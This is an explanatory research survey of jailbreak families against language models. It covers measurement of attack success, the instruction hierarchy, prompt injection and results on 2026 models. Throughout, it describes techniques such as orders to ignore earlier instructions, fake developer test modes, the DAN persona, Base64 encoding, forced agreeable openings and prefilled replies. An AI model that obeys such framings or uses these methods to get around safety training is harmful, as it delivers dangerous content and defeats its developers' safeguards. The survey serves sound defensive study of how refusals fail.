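# Jailbreak attack families and unintended learned associations in language models

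## What is a jailbreak, and how do models learn to refuse?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its safety training taught it to refuse. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers train them to refuse requests such as those for weapon instructions or help with fraud. Some jailbreaks order the model to ignore its rules. Others change how the model interprets the situation by putting the request in a story, a cipher, or a language that few people write online. WildTeaming, an automated tool that mines real conversations between users and chatbots, found about 5,700 clusters of jailbreak tactics, according to *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026).

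Jailbreaks are possible because refusal is a tendency the model learns from examples. Training makes refusal likely after certain kinds of text, and a jailbreak is text that makes it less likely. Researchers disagree about what the model learns to associate with refusal, and in particular about how often it responds to an accidental feature of harmful requests, such as their wording or tone, instead of the harm.

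### From text predictor to assistant

A language model starts out as a text predictor. In pretraining, developers run a neural network over an enormous body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Most companies keep the details private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on a further 100 billion tokens of selected maths, code and question-answering text, and then on long documents.

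A pretrained language model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style, since both patterns occur in what people write.

Post-training turns the next-token predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised training on example conversations in which an assistant responds well to a user's request. The model still learns by predicting the next token. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, so the model learns to predict a refusal after similar requests. Next, in preference training, developers supply a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025)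 describes a version aimed at safety, in which the developers sampled eight responses from a small model, Qwen3-4B, to each harmful prompt in a training set and built the reinforcement learning data from them.

Refusals make up a small part of post-training data. The Olmo 3 recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Tool use accounts for 227,579 of the supervised examples. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs.

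Training after pretraining can greatly reduce unsafe answers. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage of its training on harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, though the other 61% were not necessarily refusals, since a pretrained model can also produce irrelevant text. The figure fell to 3.0% after training on supervised examples. It rose again with preference training, and was 3.9% for the finished assistant. On a second benchmark the increase was larger, from 4.8% after the supervised stage to 9.8% at the end. Later training can therefore undo some of the effect of earlier training. The rate of unsafe answers can also change while the weights stay fixed. Turning on the step-by-step "thinking" mode of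 a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised it from 31.7% to 40.8%.

Refusal has no built-in connection to harm. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 model on 8,790 examples to refuse mathematics, and it then refused 95.1% of a set of grade-school word problems. Further training on ordinary questions and answers undid the effect. The model had generalised from examples in which refusals followed maths questions, without a policy on arithmetic. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests in the same way. Companies often add separate classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs, but these also learn from examples.

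A model that learns to refuse from examples can generalise too far and refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. This is called over-refusal. For example, a model might decline to explain how to "kill" a computer process. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that the same instruction tuning that made attacks less successful also made models refuse more harmless prompts. Developers try to reduce over-refusal by training models to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones. For this purpose, WildJailbreak, a public training set of roughly 262,000 prompts and responses, includes harmless queries that copy the structure or style of harmful ones.

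### Activations and probes

Nobody can read a refusal rule off a model's weights, so researchers study what triggers refusals by looking at the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the language of a sentence. She runs a thousand French and a thousand Spanish sentences through it and saves one layer's activation for the last token of each. She then trains a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and outputs "French" if the total passes a threshold. If the probe also correctly classifies sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about language, and the probe's coefficients give a direction in the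 space of activations that runs from Spanish to French. The model may not use that information, however. To find out, she has to intervene, for instance by shifting the activations along that direction, and see whether the output changes language.

### What an attack success rate counts

Outside the model, the standard measurement is the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack, as scored by a judge. The judge is nearly always a program. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common form as

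$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\right]$$

where $q_i$ is one of $n$ harmful requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on attempt $t$, $K$ is the number of attempts allowed, and $J$ is the judge, which outputs 1 for success. The formula counts requests, not attempts. One success in a hundred tries scores the same as a hundred.

Whether an attack counts as a success then depends largely on the judge, $J$. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists six different criteria of success used across seven well-known jailbreak studies, including the absence of refusal phrases, harmfulness, and violation of a particular company's policy. The crudest judge is keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock phrase like "I'm sorry" as a success. Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled responses, or language models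 that apply a written rubric. In StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, a refusal scores 0. Any other response is rated from 1 to 5 for how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, and scores $(s+c-2)/8$.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results in all three ways. Three of the attacks show how far apart the scores can be:

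| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages such as Zulu or Hmong | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks when responses are judged by keywords and last when they are judged by rubric. The rankings differ because a response can contain no refusal phrase and still not answer the request. On one model, Vicuna, 31 of the 50 scored responses just translated the request back into English. But the other two rows show that the rubric judge isn't always stricter.

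*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges of jailbreak success against human labels, using the same underlying language model for the five that need one. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and 95.2% in another. The StrongREJECT rubric came second on both, and judges that give a single overall verdict did worse. On the second dataset, which contained only responses that had passed a refusal filter, human labellers agreed with only 64.7% of the JailbreakBench judge's "success" verdicts.

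*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It collected 6,642 human labels on responses to several attacks and found that four automatic judges did little better than chance. One was the HarmBench classifier, which agreed with human labels 88.3% of the time on Mu's first dataset. The two results are compatible because *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy cases, plain refusals. The remaining cases matter in practice because some attacks generate thousands of candidates and stop at the first one the judge accepts. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack of this kind had the highest raw success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

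### Tries, settings and threat models

The number of attempts can matter as much as the judge. Chatbots normally pick each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. For example, if $p = 0.01$ and $K = 90$, this probability is about 60%.

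Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, unaltered and with no jailbreak. On a single try, none succeeded according to any of the three judges. Over a hundred tries, half of the requests succeeded at least once according to the rubric judge, and 42% did according to an informal reading by hand. Keyword matching gave 100%, partly because it counted gibberish as success. The experiment is small and the model is old, but the result is what we would expect if refusal is a learned tendency rather than a hard rule.

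Some published comparisons are misleading because they allow one attack more attempts than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study in which an attack that only varies the sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters. The sampling attack kept the best of 392 responses per request, while GCG got only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses per request from a Llama 2 model at a high randomness setting, with no jailbreak added, the success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another group's comparison had scored 88% on the same requests and model, though with a different judge.

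Most attacks also have their own settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried 36 versions of one attack on Mistral-7B. The attack teaches the model a made-up letter code. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests and the average version on about 16%, while 100% of requests succeeded with at least one version. A paper could accurately report any of these three numbers as the attack's success rate. Settings can also change which of two attacks ranks higher. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat nested fiction by 64% to 32%. After they gave the fiction attack five responses instead of one and cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, the fiction attack beat the rewording attack by 66% to 16%.

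According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity under the same threat model, and if the judge misses successes and wrongly flags failures at the same rates in both cases. A threat model states what the attacker wants, what access he has and what counts as success. Equal overall judge accuracy is not enough. Suppose the true success rate on two models is 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If on one model it catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. If on the other it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it.

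Benchmarks sometimes include harmless requests that are labeled as harmful. For example, one benchmark that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a question about tips for using adult dating apps.

For these reasons, a 90% success rate in one paper and a 60% rate in another don't show which attack is stronger. Differences within a single study that uses the same requests, judge and number of tries are much better evidence, although the judge may still favour one style of response.

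### When the model complies badly

A model can also stop refusing and still give a poor answer. It is hard to check how good a set of weapon instructions is, and nobody should want to, so Nikolić and colleagues used their maths-refusing models instead. They jailbroke the models into doing the maths and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that goes missing:

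$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

Here BaseUtil is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered. The tax varied widely between attacks. Filling the prompt with many examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions barely reduced accuracy, while attacks that use a second language model to rewrite the request cut it by up to 92%. How often an attack got past the refusal did not predict how much it reduced accuracy.

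To test jailbreaks against real safety training, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to be about counting bombs instead of apples. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of the reworded problems. The researchers also wrote control versions about subjects such as unicorns, in case unusual subject matter alone lowered the model's accuracy. Compared with the control, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

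They found that jailbroken models lost no less performance as size increased from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. That finding has not held up for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to a range of Anthropic's Claude models. The weakest, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. The choice of attacks probably explains part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 relied on ciphers, which stronger models can decode, but a weak model that can't decode the question can't answer it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

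## How do the main families differ from explicit instructions?

An explicit-instruction attack directly orders the model to behave as the attacker wants. For a harmless example, Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse mathematics, so a model refuses when a user asks for 12 × 15. The attacker can repeat the question and add an order to ignore all earlier instructions, or forbid the model to apologise or say that it can't help. He can also claim an exemption, such as that the rule against maths doesn't apply to teachers, or that the model is in a test mode with no rules. The plain question is the baseline for all of these attacks, because an attack has achieved something only if the model refuses without it.

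A context-based attack changes how the model interprets the situation. The same arithmetic problem might appear as a line in a play set in a classroom, or as the only blank in an answer key. Nothing in the prompt tells the model to break a rule. Developers now train models to ignore instructions from people without the authority to give them, but that training doesn't obviously apply to a prompt that contains no such instruction.

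### The instruction hierarchy

A model receives text from several sources. The system message comes from the company that runs the model, the developer message from whoever built the app, and the user message from the person typing. Tool messages hold search results, files and other material the model fetches. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, ranks these sources in that order. Model developers train models to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

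Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule formally. Start with $R_0$, every response the model could give, and work down the ranking one source at a time. If $S_k$ contains the responses that obey source $k$, the responses still allowed after that source are

$$R_k = \begin{cases} R_{k-1} & \text{if nothing in } R_{k-1} \text{ obeys source } k \\ R_{k-1} \cap S_k & \text{if something does} \end{cases}$$

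and whatever remains after the lowest source is acceptable. Suppose the system message demands a particular file format and the user wants the word "kiwi" included. Some responses do both, so both instructions count. If the system message says to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for the PIN, no response satisfies both, and the user's instruction drops out.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind. Each exercise had a fixed high-priority instruction, a gap for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checked the response. A second model, without safety guardrails, filled the gap by proposing a message, testing it on GPT-5-Mini, and revising it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini earned reward when it followed the high-priority instruction. It could have learned a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password came up, so the researchers added harmless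 requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The exercises left out jailbreaks because a simple program can't judge whether an answer is harmful. Even so, unsafe behaviour on general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message included a safety policy.

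The hierarchy settles conflicts between messages, so it most directly addresses the order to ignore earlier instructions. It also addresses forged system messages, which Guo and colleagues held out of training and used as a test. It covers a ban on refusing or a claimed exemption only if a higher-ranked message contains the rule the user wants to cancel. If the system message is empty, a plain harmful request conflicts with nothing, and only refusal training can stop it. A context-based attack can succeed even when the ranking works perfectly, because a model might put the system message first and still fail to recognise that its safety policy covers a scene in a play.

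The ranking doesn't always work, either. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes models that miss the relevant instruction, models that rank it wrongly, and models that reason correctly but still break the rule in their answer. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request, even though developers train for the opposite.

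On the newest models, explicit conflicts between messages are nearly solved, but jailbreaks are less so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness on hierarchy tests, which include users trying to override system messages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gap between Astra's two scores may come from harder jailbreak tests, since OpenAI uses attacker models to write prompts specifically to beat its earlier models.

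### The context-based families

The families differ in which part of the prompt they alter. The causes in the last column are hypotheses, and some have much better support than others.

| Family | What changes in the prompt | What stays the same | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Neutral or indirect words replace the ones that usually go with harm | The information the user wants, in ordinary prose | Training linked refusal to particular words |
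| Style, language and encoding | The register, sentence pattern, language or alphabet, as in verse, Zulu or a cipher | The meaning of the request | The model can read forms of text that its refusal training hardly covered |
| Persona and persuasion | Who the model is supposed to be, who is asking, or why | The information the user wants, often word for word | The model stays in character, or gives weight to reasons as people do in the text it learned from |
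| Examples and imitated text | What surrounds the request: invented earlier turns, a half-finished document, the first words of the reply | The request | A text predictor tends to continue the pattern in front of it |
| Gradual multi-turn escalation | The request arrives in stages, each a small step beyond the last | The final goal | Having gone along with earlier steps makes the next one more likely |
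| Optimised strings and random variation | A meaningless string at the end, or scrambled letters and capitals | The request, still readable | The string pushes the model towards an agreeable opening; random changes give the attacker more draws |

The third column shows why these attacks are useful for research. If two prompts ask for the same thing and the model reliably refuses only one, some difference between them affected the refusal.

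Attacks outside the laboratory usually change several things at once. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, most from papers, code repositories and online forums and a few of their own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for instance by placing it in the gaps of an invented technical manual. Another 21 are additions, such as personas, invented earlier turns and bans on refusing. The rest are 17 transformations, such as ciphers and text turned into pictures, and 6 follow-up messages. Even with at most one transformation per prompt, there are more than 100 million valid combinations.

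### Orders inside contexts

A persona prompt usually includes an instruction. For example, "You are a maths teacher who never turns a pupil away" both assigns a role and forbids refusal. Explicit and context-based attacks therefore lie on a continuum, and a prompt's place on it depends on how much of its effect comes from the instruction.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt attacks, shows how hard it is to sort whole prompts. It classifies pieces of text by what the attacker changes: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the response. An order to ignore earlier instructions changes the instruction itself, while a ban on refusing constrains the form of the response. A claim of authority in ordinary prose is a reason to comply, but the same claim inside a fake system tag changes the apparent source.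 Telling the model that it is in a special mode or giving it a persona changes the situation.

Under these rules, the attacks introduced earlier as explicit instructions fall into four classes. The claimed exemption is the least like an order because "This is a test environment" is a statement about the world. A model that acts on it may be responding as it would to any other false premise.

Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to apply their classes to 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and checked a sample by hand. The median template combined two classes and three techniques, and only 38.3% stayed within one class. Of the 391 templates that constrained the response, for example by banning refusal, only three did nothing else. These templates come from collections of prompt injections, so the proportions for jailbreaks could differ. But if bans on refusal nearly always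 appear alongside other techniques, we can learn little about a ban's effect from the success rate of a prompt that contains one.

Removing the ban on refusing would test whether the attack depends on it. With the maths-refusing model, a researcher would run four versions of the same question: plain, with only the teacher persona, with only the ban, and with both. If the persona alone works as well as the combination, the ban was unnecessary. If the ban alone works as well, the attack was an explicit instruction and the persona added nothing. It's also possible that only the combination works. A fifth version might replace the ban with a description of the teacher, who "loves explaining sums to anyone who asks". If that succeeds as often as the ban did, the attack didn't depend on being phrased as a command.

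Timm and colleagues did something similar on a large scale. They built 1,000 attacks by combining techniques at random, then compared the success rates of attacks with and without each technique. Some techniques made almost no difference, and some made attacks less successful. Others raised success across several models and subjects, or helped in one case and hurt in another. The published chart numbers the techniques instead of naming them, so readers can't tell whether orders or changes of context contributed more. The results do show that a successful prompt can contain parts that have no effect, so a jailbreak's most striking sentence may not be why it works.

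### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, defeating safety training, and prompt injection by its method, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides instructions from an application or a user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

An attack can be a prompt injection, a jailbreak, or both. A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor has broken the shop's rules but no safety rule, so this is an injection but not a jailbreak. The "grandma" exploit asks the model to play a grandmother who used to recite forbidden information at bedtime. If the model has no system message, this is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no instruction to override. An attack is both when, for example, a user persuades an app's chatbot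 to ignore the safety policy in its system message and explain how to commit fraud.

An injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker plants text in a web page, email or file for a model to read while working for somebody else. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that an indirect injection can't be identified from its text alone. An instruction to delete a certain file is legitimate if the user gives it while tidying up, but an attack if it comes from a stranger's document and doesn't serve the user's task. They classify such cases by whose instruction the model followed and whether the resulting action served an authorised purpose. A weapon recipe, by contrast, is objectionable because of its content, even when an authorised user asks for it.

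One can stretch the hierarchy to cover jailbreaks. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) counts a jailbreak as a hierarchy failure when the resulting behaviour conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several companies' documents, place safety training in its own tier above the system message. This reasonably describes what developers want, but it is less convincing as a description of the mechanism, because safety training creates a tendency in the model's weights, and the prompt may contain no safety instruction for the model to rank first.

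Jailbreaks and prompt injections share techniques. Personas, bans on refusing and meaningless strings all began in jailbreak research and now appear in injections too. Measurements of one kind of attack are harder to apply to the other. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, robustness to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. In an outside benchmark of 1,810 selected attacks, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these figures measures how often Astra gives dangerous answers to the person using it.

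### How the attacks fare on models of 2026

A harmful answer can fail to reach the user because the model refuses or because a separate filter, such as a classifier, blocks it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the documentation for these Anthropic models, reports that they are the same model except that Fable has added classifiers. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for these classifiers and accepts that they will block some harmless requests.

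OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in Astra's system card without its production filters, so the tests measure the model's own refusals. Most outside testers send prompts to a company's service and see only the responses. If the service has filters, their tests measure the model and the filters together.

Explicit claims of exemption still work almost every time on at least one major open-weight model. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the nonprofit FAR.AI with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but a prompt that simulated a developer test mode with no restrictions succeeded every time. That prompt had been posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. Inventing a user with special authorisation succeeded 99.6% of the time, as did an attack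 closer to the imitated-text family, which started the model's reply with a fake safety assessment that rated the request as safe.

A perfect score on plain requests is almost no help in predicting how a model will respond to an attack. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so the developer can't patch the copies already in circulation.

The results for Anthropic's models are very different. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. The attacks included fixed templates, such as ciphers, invented examples, encyclopedia-style framing and "DAN" ("do anything now"), an old persona that claims to have no rules.

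| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: write several versions, drop the worst, rewrite the rest | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The top two rows show how much an attacker gains from reading refusals and trying again. They don't rank families, because tree search and repeated rewriting are ways of finding a prompt, and the prompt that works could rely on a persona, a change of wording or anything else. The other two rows compare kinds of prompt more directly, and persuasion does much better than the templates. That could be because persuasion is harder to train against, or because the templates are old and public while a language model writes each persuasive prompt afresh. Timm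 and colleagues expected companies to have patched the exact wording of published prompts, so they adapted the prompts.

Persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, the model it replaced. Franco used a newer attacker model for the later tests, so a more persuasive attacker may explain some of the rise. Filters may also matter. Fable 5 returned a response to only 56.1% of the tree-search attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When the models did respond, the attack succeeded about equally often on both. An outside filter would produce that pattern, but so would a model that often declines to reply, and testers can't distinguish the two through a public interface.

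Timm and colleagues also looked for universal jailbreaks, a harder goal for an attacker. They define one as a single reusable prompt that works on more than 75% of requests in some dangerous subject. In July 2026 they tried their 1,000 random combinations and 500 more built by an experienced tester. None was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the tester's were universal, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 were. Finding one by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the likely cost above $14,000, if such a prompt exists at all.

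The expert's prompts worked best in the same subjects as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across models and subjects, so he seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Ten of his prompts were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no more resistant in the other four subjects. xAI's defences probably target biological content, since countering the techniques themselves would probably have reduced successes in every subject.

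Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, allows them and has had more success. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks with tools. Testing with the leaderboard's fixed prompts had found none for that model. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release.

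These results are compatible with Franco's. A search that tailors a new prompt to each request can succeed on 5% of requests covering a broad set of harms, including misinformation, even if no fixed prompt reliably elicits weapons or hacking advice from the same model. A team of experts working for hours may also find a prompt that works where 1,500 ready-made combinations failed.

The institute measures progress by how long its red team (the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses) takes to break a model. Davies, who leads the team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that it has broken every system it has tested, but that over six months the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. He attributes the increase to engineering effort. More capable models were not much harder to break, and capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

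## What would count as an unintended association?

Most explanations of jailbreaks go back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways that safety training can fail. In the first, competing objectives, a prompt sets one of the model's trained goals, such as following instructions, against the goal of refusing. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its refusal training didn't cover. A third explanation, which neither of these requires, is that the model has learned an accidental link between some harmless feature of a prompt and refusal. It is easy to confuse with the other two because all three can predict that the same prompt will work.

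### The two explanations from 2023

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with one of the other two. Suppose the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeable sentence. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, and this one looks harmless, so the model writes the sentence. In its training text, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the likeliest continuation is an answer. Forbidding apologies works similarly, because it makes the words that usually begin a refusal less likely, and once the model has started answering, it tends to continue.

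The main example of mismatched generalisation was Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read it in pretraining. Their refusal training probably contained few harmful requests in Base64, so they could understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including an unaltered control, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the companies could already have trained against them. The researchers labelled every response by hand. Unaltered requests succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude, while the best combination of techniques succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each of these two models.

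To check their explanations, they also changed one part of an attack at a time:

| Version of the attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply must open with an agreeable sentence | 22% | 0% |
| Reply must open with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against typical refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
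| Only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% |

The evidence about refusal wording is the most convincing. The rules worked on eight of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and five with Claude, but on none after the researchers inverted them. The evidence about the opening sentence is weaker, since the difference between seven successes and two could be chance, and neither version worked on Claude.

Mismatched generalisation may not fully explain the Base64 results. If encoded requests worked simply because they fell outside refusal training, encoding the request should have been enough, but it did little unless the reply was encoded too. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of the reply already written affects whether the model refuses. The agreeable opening exploits the same effect, so their clearest case of mismatched generalisation may also involve competing objectives. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results support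 mismatched generalisation better. That model usually couldn't understand Base64, and the attack succeeded on only 3% of requests, so this weakness came with the ability to read the encoding.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that larger models won't resolve the conflict between refusing and predicting text, or close the gaps in what refusal training covers. The training method behind GPT-4 includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, so some of that conflict is built in. Each new ability is also one more thing for refusal training to cover.

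The companies had not published the training data or the weights, so the study offers only what its authors call "indirect confirmation". Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood. Researchers nevertheless use the two explanations to classify attacks, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

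*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence for competing objectives. The researchers studied an attack that takes a phrase inviting the model to continue and moves it from inside the user's message to just after it. In Llama 2, they looked at attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They called heads "safety heads" if switching them off made the attack succeed more often, and "continuation heads" if switching them off made it succeed less often. On one benchmark, the attack normally succeeded 16.0% of the time. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut this to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The researchers sorted the heads by their effect on this attack, so the labels may not describe what the heads do elsewhere. But separate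 parts of the model do push towards answering and refusing, as competing objectives would predict.

### When is a correlation spurious?

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious when neither causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Large tides and bright nights tend to coincide because both depend on the phase of the moon, so one is useful for predicting the other, even though holding back the tide wouldn't darken the sky.

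Machine learning researchers use the word "spurious" more loosely. Of 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it failed to hold on new data (126 papers) and that it was irrelevant to the task (104). A classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them has learned something true about photographs of cows, and this is a mistake only because the developer wanted it to recognise the animal. Whether a correlation is spurious in this sense therefore depends partly on what the developer intended.

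An unintended association is a learned link between a cue and a behaviour that developers did not aim for, where the cue is not a reliable sign of harm. If a model becomes more likely to refuse when a prompt names a nerve agent, the link may be crude, but it may not qualify as unintended, because the developers may have wanted it and the name is some evidence of harm. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a test of language understanding no single word should predict the right answer, because even "amazing" can appear in a bad review. That standard makes sense for a test of understanding, but it is too strict for refusals, because some words are more common in dangerous requests.

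Here is an invented example of a cue that does qualify. A developer has 1,000 training prompts paired with refusals and 10,000 paired with answers. The phrase "walk me through" appears in 600 of the refused prompts and 300 of the answered ones. Then

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{phrase}) = \frac{600}{600 + 300} \approx 67\%, \qquad P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1{,}000}{11{,}000} \approx 9\%.$$

The refusal rate is 4% without the phrase. The phrase strongly predicts refusal, but people also use it when they ask about bread and tax forms.

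Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, look at such links from the other direction. They count a sentence pattern as spuriously predictive when it is much more frequent in one subject area than in the dataset as a whole. By that measure, the phrase occurs in 60% of refused prompts but only 8% of all prompts. Gardner and colleagues add a check that the gap isn't a fluke:

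$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the refusal rate with the phrase, $p_0$ is the rate we would expect if the phrase were uninformative, and $n$ is the number of prompts that contain it. With $p_0$ set to the 9% base rate, $z$ is about 60, and any value above 5 would be very hard to explain by chance.

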